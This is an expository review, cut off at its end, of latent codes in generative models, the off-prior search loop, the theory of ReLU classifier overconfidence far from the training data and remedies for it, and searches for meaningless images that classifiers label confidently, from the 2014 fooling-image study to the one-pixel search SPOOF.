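# Latent codes at the edge of a model's training domain: what models produce, what they predict, and what this shows about their representations

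## Latent codes, training domains and three meanings of "boundary"

A latent code is a vector, often of a few hundred numbers, that a generative model turns into an output such as a picture of a face or the structure of a molecule. The term also covers the vector an encoder network produces when it compresses an existing input. A generative model learns from one kind of data, its training domain, and during training it usually receives codes from one probability distribution, its prior. After training, a user can give it any code, and a computer search for outputs with some desired property often moves to codes that the prior would almost never produce.

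Researchers have asked three questions about the results. The first is whether a classifier still gives confident labels to artefacts that mean nothing to a person. The second is how a classifier loses accuracy as inputs or codes move away from the training data. The third is whether outputs from the edges of a latent space still reflect the training domain, and so could show what the model has learned.

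### From an input to a confidence

A classifier computes one number for each class it knows, the logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits a₁ … a_K into probabilities:

p_i = exp(a_i) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(a_K))

*Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) describes this as an exponential, which makes every class score positive, followed by a division, which makes the scores add up to one. The largest resulting probability is the classifier's confidence.

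Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of −8, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities, although every score is low. Doubling the gaps, to 4, 2 and 0, raises the top probability to 0.87. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the classifier has no output for "none of the above", and *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) points out that its confidence can therefore be arbitrarily high on an input unlike anything in training. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects warnings from the literature, going back to 2016, that people misread softmax output as a measure of how certain the model is. The output is still called "confidence", but the term does not imply that it is reliable.

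### From a code to an output

An autoencoder consists of two networks, an encoder that compresses an input into a code and a decoder that rebuilds the input from the code. Training reduces the difference between the input and its reconstruction. A plain autoencoder has no prior, meaning no specified distribution from which to draw codes for new outputs. The variational autoencoder (VAE) adds one. For each input, its encoder outputs the mean and spread of a distribution over codes, and training penalises distributions that differ from a standard Gaussian, in which each coordinate is drawn independently with mean 0 and variance 1. To generate a new output, one draws a code from that Gaussian and decodes it.

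In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns codes drawn from the prior into images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish those images from real ones. The two networks train against each other. A GAN has no encoder, so finding the code for an existing photograph requires a search, called inversion.

StyleGAN, a GAN best known for its faces, adds a mapping network that turns the drawn code into an intermediate vector of 512 numbers, which controls the layers of the generator. Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, searched for a separate vector for each of 18 layers, which allows combinations that the mapping network never produces. The intermediate vectors have no prior fixed in advance, but Wulff and Torralba (2020), in *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space*, found that undoing the mapping network's last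 nonlinear step leaves them close to Gaussian, so the term "off-prior" can be used for them too.

A latent diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, uses an autoencoder to compress images into small grids of numbers. A second network learns to remove noise from noisy versions of these grids. To generate an image, the model starts from pure Gaussian noise, removes the noise a little at a time, and decodes the finished grid. Flow matching, a closely related method, trains the network to predict the velocity that carries noise to data along a path. Both methods can run without further randomness (Bodin, Stere and colleagues, 2024, *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*). The starting noise then completely determines the image and serves as the latent code.

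Practitioners also call the compressed grid a latent, and this grid need not resemble Gaussian noise. The encoder of the image generator FLUX.2 produces a grid of vectors, each containing 32 numbers. In *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) found that these vectors had an average length of 9.43, compared with 5.61 for Gaussian noise vectors of the same dimension.

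### The search loop

Most of the strange outputs in this literature come from a short loop that uses a generator G and any score s, such as the probability that a classifier assigns to "cat".

```
draw a starting code z from the prior
repeat until the score stops rising:
    gradient ascent:       z ← z + η · (gradient of s(G(z)) with respect to z)
    evolutionary search:   z' = z + a small random change
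                           replace z by z' if s(G(z')) > s(G(z))
return G(z)
```

The gradient is the direction in code space in which the score rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) applies this version to the noise of a diffusion model. This version needs a score with a derivative, and every step runs the whole generator. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025), for example, used 50 steps per image, each with 100 rounds of noise removal. Evolutionary search needs only the score, so it also works when the score comes from a laboratory assay. *Match the Geometry Before the Surrogate* (Průšek, Novozámský and Šroubek, 2026) tested a simple form of it on molecules with a limit of 30 evaluations: five given molecules, 16 random codes, then nine small steps from the best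 code so far.

Without G, the search is over pixels directly, and it can produce fooling images, which people cannot recognise but a classifier labels with high confidence. The same procedure is called activation maximisation when the score is the activity of a chosen unit, feature or class in a network.

Only the first line of the loop ties z to the prior. Plumerault, Le Borgne and Hudelot (2020), in *Controlling Generative Models with Continuous Factors of Variations*, found that an unconstrained search for the code of a given picture led to regions of low likelihood and unrealistic reconstructions. They capped the code's norm (its Euclidean length) at √d, where d is the number of coordinates. *P-Flow* (2026) sets the norm to exactly √d by projecting the code back onto a sphere.

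### Why Gaussian codes lie in a thin shell

The figure √d follows from adding up many independent coordinates. The squared norm of a Gaussian code is

‖z‖² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²

and by definition this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. Each squared coordinate has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean d and variance 2d. Near d, the square-root function has slope 1/(2√d). Taking the root therefore multiplies the variance by 1/(4d), and 2d × 1/(4d) = 1/2. The norm sits close to √d with a standard deviation of about 0.71, however large d is. As d grows the shell keeps its thickness while its radius increases, and some authors compare it to a soap bubble.

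Some published versions of this calculation contain errors. *On Latent Distributions Without Finite Mean in Generative Models* (Leśniak, Sieradzki and Podolak, 2018) derives a general variance of σ²/(4μ), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of one squared coordinate. For a Gaussian, μ is 1 and σ² is 2, so the variance should be 1/2, but the paper prints 1. Plumerault and colleagues print a limit of 0. Simulations in *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) support 1/2. About 99.7% of draws fell within 2.1 units of the expected radius, which is three standard deviations if the variance is 1/2.

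For d = 512, the mean norm is about 22.6, using the close approximation √(d − ½) given by Meral and colleagues. The 99th percentile is about 24.3, so only about one code in a hundred is more than 7% longer than average. Roughly one in 1,200 is more than 10% longer, and fewer than one in a billion is more than 20% longer. In two dimensions, the 99th percentile is about 2.4 times the average length, so drawings on paper are a poor guide to how much lengths vary in 512 dimensions.

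Codes well inside the shell are also off-prior, even though the Gaussian's density peaks at the zero vector, where for d = 512 it is about 10¹¹¹ times the density on the shell. The probability of landing at distance r from the centre is proportional to r^(d−1) · exp(−r²/2), and the first factor, which reflects how little room there is near the centre, makes this probability tiny for small r. Tang and colleagues make the same point about diffusion noise. The midpoint of two independent draws falls inside the shell, with a norm of about √(d/2), or 16 in this example, which is some nine standard deviations too short. A cap at √d allows all these short codes but excludes nearly half of ordinary draws.

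A wrong norm shows that a code is off-prior, but a code with the right norm can be off-prior too. Bodin and colleagues gave two image generators a vector whose entries were all equal, scaled to the most likely norm, and generation failed. Random draws rescaled to the same norm gave realistic images. *NoiseTilt* (2026) reports severe failures from noise with structured spatial correlations, also with the norm unchanged. A better check is whether the entries as a whole look like Gaussian draws, for which Bodin and colleagues use standard normality tests.

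### Three boundaries

Writers use "boundary" or "edge" for three things that lie in different spaces.

The edge of the prior is the boundary, in the space of codes, around the region where samples from the prior usually fall. For a Gaussian, this region has an inner edge as well as an outer one. Codes become rarer gradually, so drawing a precise line requires choosing a percentile.

The edge of the training domain is a boundary in the space of outputs. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) define the outside of the domain as the set of all x with q(x) < ε, where q is the true probability density of the data and ε is zero or vanishingly small. They can compute q for toy data, but nobody knows q for photographs of faces, so a person or another network has to judge whether a generated face lies outside the domain.

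A decision boundary is the set of points in a classifier's input space where two classes tie for the highest probability, which under softmax means that their logits are equal. It separates classes but need not enclose the training data, so the region classified as "cat" can extend indefinitely beyond the images that resemble cats. Confidence on the boundary cannot exceed one half. A meaningless image classified with 99% confidence is therefore outside the training domain but not on a decision boundary. An ambiguous handwritten digit can be on a decision boundary in the middle of the training domain.

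### Off-prior codes and off-domain outputs

The generator maps some latent codes at the edge of the prior to outputs at the edge of the training domain, and others to outputs well inside it. The same is true of codes well inside the prior.

| | Output within the training domain | Off-domain output |
|---|---|---|
| **Code typical of the prior** | An ordinary face from a face generator | A hand with extra fingers from a generator trained on real hands |
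| **Off-prior code** | A valid molecule, or a face, whose code lies far from typical draws | A car from a face generator |

In ordinary sampling, typical codes sometimes produce off-domain outputs. Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on images that contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, and a small fraction of its samples showed the same shape twice. *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues, 2020) proves a theorem about GANs whose training data form two separate clusters. If the generator samples both clusters equally and there is a limit on how fast its output can change with the code, some outputs must fall in the gap between the clusters. This is because the generator is continuous, so its output has to cross the gap as the code moves from one that produces the first cluster to one that produces the second. The guaranteed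 share of samples in the gap grows with the gap's width and shrinks if the output can change faster.

The opposite mismatch appears when real data goes through an encoder. Průšek and colleagues encoded 249,455 molecules with a VAE whose codes have 256 coordinates. The codes' norms averaged 7.98, with a standard deviation of 0.71, while draws from the prior average about 16. Part of this gap arises because they measured the mean of each molecule's cloud of codes, without the added spread. However, people use these means when they search such a space, and the means lie far inside the shell. Wulff and Torralba report something similar in StyleGAN, where the layer-by-layer search often places even face photographs in badly behaved regions. When they kept the codes near their fitted Gaussian, viewers judged the blends between two faces more realistic in about 90% of comparisons.

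The standard example of off-prior codes with off-domain outputs comes from Abdal and colleagues, who made a StyleGAN trained on faces reproduce cats, cars and paintings. In their set of 25 images, the codes for faces lay about 31 units from the average code, those for cats 71, for cars 83 and for paintings 104.

Researchers disagree about whether keeping a search on-prior also keeps its outputs on-domain. Tang and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a black duck and optimised the noise for brightness, and after 50 steps the duck was white. They blame noise that had drifted into improbable regions, and penalising improbable noise did keep the images closer to their prompts at similar levels of reward. A white duck is an ordinary picture, so it is off-domain only relative to the prompt. Zhai and colleagues reply that constraining the noise is not enough, because tiny changes in noise can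 produce very different images. When they rewarded darkness, the method with the penalty still produced almost completely black pictures that had lost the white cat in the prompt. Their own method instead penalises change in the distribution of images. The two results are compatible if off-prior noise is one of several causes of off-domain images. The duplicated shapes also suggest this, since they came from ordinary noise with no search.

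## What theory says about networks far from their training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU classifiers, a very common kind, become almost certain of one class when their input moves far enough in almost any direction. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports an apparently opposite effect, in which predictions drifted towards a cautious average as images and texts became less like the training data. The two results concern different ways in which inputs can depart from the training data, and later work on network architecture helps to show where each applies.

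### The ReLU confidence theorem

A neural network alternates between affine maps, which multiply their input by a matrix and add a constant vector, and activation functions, which transform each resulting number separately. The ReLU (rectified linear unit), one of the most common activation functions, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

For any given input, some units output zero and the rest pass their value on. Among inputs that share the same pattern of active units, the whole network acts as a single affine map. There are finitely many patterns, and the inputs that share one form a convex region with flat sides. Within such a region, the logit of class k is

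a_k(x) = v_k · x + c_k

where the vector v_k and the number c_k do not change. Convolutions, residual connections and pooling keep the network piecewise affine, so the theorem covers many standard image classifiers.

Hein and colleagues multiply an input x by a growing factor t, which moves it outwards along a ray from the origin. Their proof has four steps.

1. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and enter it again. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
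2. In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes k and l is t(v_k − v_l) · x + (c_k − c_l).
3. Let k be the class for which v_k · x is largest. If no other class ties with it, its lead over every other class grows in proportion to t.
4. The confidence equals 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−lead) over the other classes). Every term in the sum shrinks to zero, so the confidence tends to 1.

The theorem requires each class to have a different vector v_k within any given region. Ties in step 3 then occur only for inputs at right angles to the difference between two of these vectors. These inputs have zero volume, so the result holds for almost every ray. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this condition unless its output is constant.

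Suppose a classifier has two classes and that, in the last region of some ray, one class's logit exceeds the other's by 0.1t − 1. At t = 10 the gap is 0 and the confidence is 0.5. At t = 50 the gap is 4 and the confidence is 0.98, and at t = 110 the gap is 10 and the confidence is 0.99995. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant before the softmax. If the constant is 10, the confidence still reaches 0.99995, but at t = 1,010 instead of t = 110. Refusing to classify low-confidence inputs does not help either, because inputs far along the ray have high confidence.

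The winning class is the one whose logit rises fastest in the last region. The proof doesn't rely on any resemblance between the input and examples of that class, so near-certainty far along a ray is no evidence that the network has detected features of the class in the input.

In some applications only part of the input grows. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, Hoffmann and Klein (2026) predict the stage of a patient's disease from a brain scan and a date. They trained on data from 2005 to 2008 and also tested on data from 2016 to 2025, so the date moved far outside its training range. To extend the theorem to this case, they treat the scan's contribution to the first layer as a constant, which leaves a smaller network whose only input is time. Their corollary keeps the original condition, but it needs the classes to have different slopes in time, because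 a network whose output doesn't depend on the date could meet the original condition, and its confidence would not change however far the date advanced.

The theorem concerns distance from the origin, which can differ from distance from the training data. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied extremely wide two-layer ReLU networks whose training data lie very far from the origin. Such a network extrapolates quadratically near the origin. Earlier work had shown that it extrapolates linearly far out along a ray.

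### Classifiers that become uncertain far away

In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the N training points:

a_k(x) = w_k1 · exp(−γ‖x − x₁‖²) + … + w_kN · exp(−γ‖x − x_N‖²)

Far from every training point all the bumps vanish, the logits approach zero, and the softmax gives each of the K classes a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training point, and let W be the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. Every probability lies within ε of 1/K if

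r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(W / ln(1 + Kε))

With ten classes, γ = 1 and W = 100, a distance of 2.64 is enough to keep every probability between 0.09 and 0.11. Hein and colleagues called it a very important open problem to prove a similar result for a class of neural networks.

*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) reports the same contrast on simple two-dimensional data. Outside the training distribution, all the fully connected ReLU networks gave extreme probabilities, while two nonparametric Bayesian models gave about 0.5.

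The growth that makes a ReLU classifier confident can also help detect inputs far from the training data. If a second model estimates the density of training examples in the network's feature space, features that grow without bound eventually reach regions where the estimated density is almost zero. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting the responses of single cells, relies on a proof of this kind, which uses the same argument about rays.

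### Inputs with and without limits

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply directly to images. To see how much of the effect remains, they scaled up images of random noise until ordinarily trained classifiers reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a classifier trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 8.1 for small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and 28.1 for house numbers (SVHN).

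They then clipped the scaled images back to the permitted range. Across four datasets, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images still received more than 95% confidence. Clipping changes such images a great deal and moves them off the ray. At a factor of 8.1, for example, it sets about 88% of the values in uniform noise to the maximum. The experiment therefore shows that networks confidently classify some nonsense images within the permitted range, but the theorem does not explain this result.

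A latent code has no such limits. If a ReLU network takes codes directly as input, for example to sort molecules into classes, the theorem applies to it in full. A generator built from ReLU layers is also piecewise affine in its code, apart from any final function that squashes the pixel values, and this combination can produce saturated colours. However, the theorem describes behaviour in the limit and doesn't give a distance at which that behaviour begins. A 512-number code 20% longer than average is already far off-prior, but it may be well short of the last region on its ray.

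### Remedies and their guarantees

Hein and colleagues tried to lower confidence through training. They filled half of each training batch with blurred noise and penalised any confidence on it. In a stronger version, each training step first runs the search loop over pixels, starting from the noise image and changing each pixel value by at most 0.3, to look for the variant with the highest confidence. It then penalises the confidence on that variant. The table gives the average confidence of their CIFAR-10 classifiers.

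| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Training with optimised noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar objects) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Optimised noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

Training with plain noise lowered the network's confidence on such noise to 10%, the minimum for ten classes, but a short search near the noise images still found images that the network classified with almost full confidence. Only training with optimised noise prevented this. Neither kind of training helped with CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10. Accuracy on familiar images hardly changed.

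This training does not guarantee low confidence far from the training data, because the trained model is still a ReLU network and the theorem still applies. Hein and colleagues conclude that the training significantly raises the scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence. The median factor rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) changes the architecture instead. Its method, PreLoad, adds an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary logit is a weighted sum of the features in the network's last hidden layer, plus a constant. The extra class's logit uses the squares of those features, all with positive weights, so it grows faster than the ordinary logits as the features grow. The paper proves that, with this change,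 confidence in an ordinary class cannot tend to 1 along a ray, and that a ReLU network eventually chooses the extra class on almost every ray.

In the worked example, suppose that the losing class has a logit of 0 and the extra class has a logit of 0.001t². At t = 50, the original winner still has the highest logit, and its confidence is 0.81. At t = 110, its logit is 10 and the extra class's is 12.1, so its confidence has fallen to 0.11. The guarantee applies only in the limit of large t, so confidence can still be high at intermediate distances.

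Rashid and colleagues tested PreLoad on noise inputs scaled or shifted by 10,000. They set a threshold that 95% of genuine test images passed. On all five datasets, at least 99.4% of the noise inputs also passed with ordinary training, and none passed with PreLoad. The squares in PreLoad's extra class mattered much less on realistic unfamiliar images. PreLoad also trains that class on 300,000 auxiliary images, and an extra class without squares did about as well after similar training. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, 51.1% of unfamiliar images passed with ordinary training, 6.0% with PreLoad and 5.7% with the plain extra class.

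Hoffmann and Klein treat the last layer's weights as uncertain and average the softmax probabilities over many plausible sets of weights. Far along a ray, the features grow in proportion to t, and so do the average logit gap and its spread across the sets of weights. With two classes, the averaged confidence approaches the share of weight sets that favour the leading class. If the average gap equals one standard deviation, that share is 0.84. Averaging keeps confidence below 1 but does not bring it down to an even guess. Rashid and colleagues likewise point out that Bayesian networks are not guaranteed to reach the best confidence far from the data.

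### Reversion to the best constant guess

Kang and colleagues studied undirected shift, where the change is not chosen for its effect on the network. They compared the network's predictions with the optimal constant solution, which is the single prediction that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each class in the training data, so ten equally common classes would each get 10%. For a network trained with squared error to predict a number, it is the average training label.

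The researchers trained image networks and a small language model on eight datasets, with three kinds of loss function. The unfamiliar test sets included corrupted photographs, sketches of objects that had appeared as photographs in training, skin images from patients in another country and product reviews by other users. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. Their out-of-distribution score is the average probability the classifier gives that a test example comes from the test set. The score is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. As the score rose, predictions moved closer to the optimal constant solution, fairly consistently across losses, architectures and types of shift.

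The score measures how easily two datasets can be told apart, which is only loosely a distance. A small mark in the corner of every test image might push it close to 1. Kang and colleagues note that a narrow subset of the training data can score high even though the network handles it well. For the product reviews, they kept only the unfamiliar examples that the model misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection may itself have moved the predictions towards the constant.

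Kang and colleagues attribute this to shrinking features. Each layer multiplies the features φ it receives by a weight matrix W and adds a constant vector b, the bias. After training, W most amplifies directions that overlap with the features of training inputs. Features of unfamiliar inputs overlap less with these directions, so Wφ is smaller, and the shrinkage compounds from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the biases. They calculated what the network would output if a late layer received no signal, and the result was close to the optimal constant solution. They measured the shrinkage on rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches, and found similar trends in networks with and without normalisation layers.

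A theorem supports part of this account for idealised ReLU networks whose inputs have a norm of at most 1. In deep and wide networks of this kind, the output can stay large only if the features at every layer have a sizeable component along one particular direction. Training does nothing to make unfamiliar inputs meet this requirement.

This tendency can be used to make a network abstain more often on inputs unlike its training data. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict rewards of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining. As they added noise to the images, the network's predictions approached these values and it abstained more often. An ordinary classifier under the same rewards almost never abstained.

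Adversarial inputs were an exception. Kang and colleagues shifted every pixel of a digit slightly in the direction that increased the classifier's error. The altered digits had a higher out-of-distribution score than ordinary ones, but their features were larger at every layer and the predictions lay further from the constant. They suggest that optimisation aligns the features more closely with the weights. Speckled noise, which involves no optimisation, produced another exception. When they added it to photographs of faces, a network trained to estimate age predicted higher ages, and its predictions moved away from the constant. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

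### Outputs that level off and outputs that keep growing

Layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers, subtracts the mean of an input's features and divides by their standard deviation, so the result has the same length however large the features were. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) states that learned scaling and shifting then place the result on an ellipsoid. If the whole signal passes through such a layer, the logits cannot grow without limit, and Rashid and colleagues note that confidence can no longer tend to 1. Batch normalisation does not limit the logits in this way, because it relies on averages from the training data. A network with layer normalisation can still be overconfident, since a logit gap that levels off at 10 gives a confidence of 0.99995.

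The ellipsoid argument gives each trained network its own bound, which could be very large. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) derives a bound from the training process for infinitely wide networks that predict a number. In this idealised setting, the average prediction over random starting weights is a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training inputs. Without layer normalisation, these similarities grow with the size of the new input, and for some training sets the prediction grows without limit. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps every input's similarity to itself below a constant, which bounds the prediction for every input.

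The bound that Ziomek and colleagues print contains the square root of the largest training label. This cannot be right in general, because doubling every label also doubles the predictions. The standard argument for such weighted sums gives

|prediction| ≤ √(C · n / λ) · (largest absolute label)

where n is the number of training examples and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of similarities among them. The conclusion survives the correction. It does depend on how the network was trained, since Ziomek and colleagues also show that no single bound covers every choice of weights that fits the training data equally well.

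In a test on real data, small networks were trained to predict a measure of structural deviation in proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested on larger ones. On the larger proteins, networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variance, compared with 31% for those without it. On proteins within the training size range, all versions explained between 58% and 60%.

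Outputs also level off in networks with tanh or sigmoid activations, because these functions flatten out for large positive and negative inputs. In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) proved that the output of such a network, with a single number as input, converges exponentially to a constant on each side. In their informal summary, they place this convergence at the border of the training domain, but they prove it only as the input goes to infinity. The rate and the constants depend on the weights, and the constants need not be sensible guesses.

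Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, compared activation functions by training small networks on the curve x² between −3 and 3. Beyond that range, a ReLU network extends its outermost affine piece, which on the right is roughly the line 6x − 9. At x = 6 this gives 27, while the true value is 36. The sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The output of the network using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, kept growing on both sides but was only about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000. When the target is piecewise affine, as with |x|, extending the outermost pieces gives the right answer if the training data include the corner.

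### Architecture, distance and optimisation

Rocha and colleagues say that differences in architecture are the main reason some networks show this unlimited growth while others revert to a constant. Their networks take one number and output another, with no normalisation. Kang and colleagues used inputs with many dimensions, and many of their networks had softmax outputs or normalisation layers. Softmax does not resolve the conflict for classifiers, because probabilities that cannot exceed 1 can still approach it, as they do in the ReLU theorem.

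Distance explains more of the difference between the theorem and the experiments. Kang and colleagues rotated, blurred or replaced images, whereas the theorem concerns inputs multiplied without limit. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by t multiplies every logit by t. If blurring an image reduces the logit gap between two classes from 4 to 0.4, the confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.60. Multiplying the blurred image by 25 then raises the gap to 10 and the confidence to 0.99995, so the same network can show both behaviours. Ziomek and colleagues offer a related explanation for infinitely wide networks. When the input has very many dimensions, the similarities that determine the prediction are almost constant as long as the input's magnitude is not too large.

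At a similar distance from the training data, optimised inputs can produce much higher confidence than random ones. In the experiments by Hein and colleagues, the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 0.825 on noise. This was lower than its 0.949 on familiar photographs, as reversion would suggest, but far above the constant guess of 0.1. Searching for higher confidence within 0.3 of each pixel value raised the average to 1.000. The same search raised the digit classifier's confidence from 0.463 to 1.000. Average behaviour under undirected shift is therefore a poor guide to what a search can find nearby. Searches of this kind also produce fooling images. Undirected shift can occasionally have a similar effect, as with the ageing faces, when it happens to add a feature that the network uses.

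## Searches for meaningless images that classifiers accept with confidence

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary search to produce images that classifiers would label with high confidence. They had hoped the images would be recognisable, but most meant nothing to people, and the classifiers still labelled many of them with more than 99% confidence. Later researchers repeated the search on newer networks, started it from real photographs, and tried to train networks to resist it.

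### The 2014 experiment

Nguyen and colleagues searched for meaningless images that two networks would classify with confidence. LeNet, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, misclassified 0.94% of the MNIST test images. AlexNet was trained on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet, which cover 1,000 classes, and its top prediction was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs.

The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps the image with the highest probability so far for each class. Each step copies a random image from this archive, changes the copy at random and runs the classifier on it. If the new image has a higher probability for any class than the image stored for that class, it replaces the stored image. A changed copy of the best "lizard" can therefore become the best "baseball" and evolve further from there.

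The researchers compared two encodings, or ways of storing an image as numbers that the search can change. With the direct encoding, which stores the pixels themselves, the search starts from random noise and changes each number independently. The indirect encoding stores a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour. Passing the horizontal coordinate through a bell-shaped function makes the picture symmetric, and passing it through a sine function makes the picture repeat. Changing one number in a CPPN can alter the whole picture.

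On MNIST, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. On ImageNet, the direct encoding reached a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although it passed 99% for 45 classes. The CPPN encoding reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, which is similar to AlexNet's confidence on natural photographs. Gradient ascent on the pixels also produced mostly unrecognisable images that were classified with 99.99% confidence.

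Someone who knew the intended class could often find a hint of it, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". Many CPPN images repeated one motif. Erasing some of the copies often lowered confidence slightly, and the researchers concluded that the networks respond to parts of objects more than to their overall arrangement. The search did worst on cats and dogs. One possible explanation they give is that ImageNet has so many breeds that an image must score high for one and low for all similar breeds before the softmax gives a high probability. Another is that the network was trained on more images of cats and dogs than of anything else and overfitted them less.

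Nguyen and colleagues ran the images through a second network to find out whether they exploited quirks of a single one. When the two networks differed only in their random starting weights, they agreed on the top label for 64.4% of ImageNet images and 46.0% of MNIST images. Both gave at least 99% confidence to the same label for 6.1% of the ImageNet images and 27.3% of the MNIST images. Agreement fell to about one image in five between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures. A search against the averaged outputs of three networks still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

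Their main explanation is that decision boundaries need not enclose the training data. The ReLU theorem describes an extreme case. They suggested that a model that also estimates an input's probability could lower its confidence on improbable images, but generative models of the time could not model ImageNet.

### How the encoding limits the search

The direct encoding can represent any image, while a small CPPN can represent only regular ones. In practice, each search finds only images it can reach through a series of small improvements. Independent changes to pixels almost never add up to a coherent edge, so the direct search stays among images that look like static. The CPPN search stays among patterned images because changes to the network shift whole stripes and colour gradients.

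CPPNs can also produce recognisable images. On the website Picbreeder, people evolved CPPN images by repeatedly selecting the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top label for an image was often related to the name its creator had given it. However, searches that rewarded only confidence usually produced unrecognisable images.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the CPPN images had geometric structure because of the search method, and that images without such structure can also fool networks. They fed Gaussian noise to classifiers and counted an error whenever any class received a probability above 0.5. An MNIST network made this error on 98.35% of 10,000 noise images, with an average confidence of 92.8% on the errors, and a CIFAR-10 network made it on 93.4% of 1,000 images. To get a particular class, they added a single gradient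 step to the noise, which succeeded 75.3% of the time on average across the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

The effects of architecture fit the theory. Replacing the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit lowered the MNIST classifier's error rate from 98.35% to 68%. A radial basis function network, whose confidence falls with distance from its training points, made no errors.

This noise was stronger than anything an image file can contain, because about two thirds of the values in standard Gaussian noise fall outside the permitted pixel range. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that ImageNet might require a longer search.

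A later replication shows that the direct encoding did poorly on ImageNet mostly because the search was too short. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) reran the direct search against AlexNet with the 2014 settings, about 8,000 queries per class, and obtained a median confidence of 25.89%. With 50,000 queries per class and a larger population, the median was 99.91%.

### A search that changes one pixel at a time

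Gupta and colleagues also designed SPOOF, a much simpler search that needs only the classifier's output probabilities. For each target class, it works as follows.

1. Start with a completely black image.
2. Pick a pixel and one of its three colour channels at random.
3. Set that channel to a random value between 0 and 1.
4. Keep the change if the probability of the target class has risen, and undo it otherwise.
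5. Repeat from step 2 until 50,000 queries are used up.

They ran SPOOF and both 2014 searches against two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and against ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes and two other figures for SPOOF.

| Search | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
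|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, 2014 settings | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| CPPN, extended | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Direct, 2014 settings | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Direct, extended | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |
| Pixels changed by SPOOF | | 2.35% | 1.25% | 3.62% |
| Classes fooled by SPOOF | | 89.12% | 96.04% | 100% |

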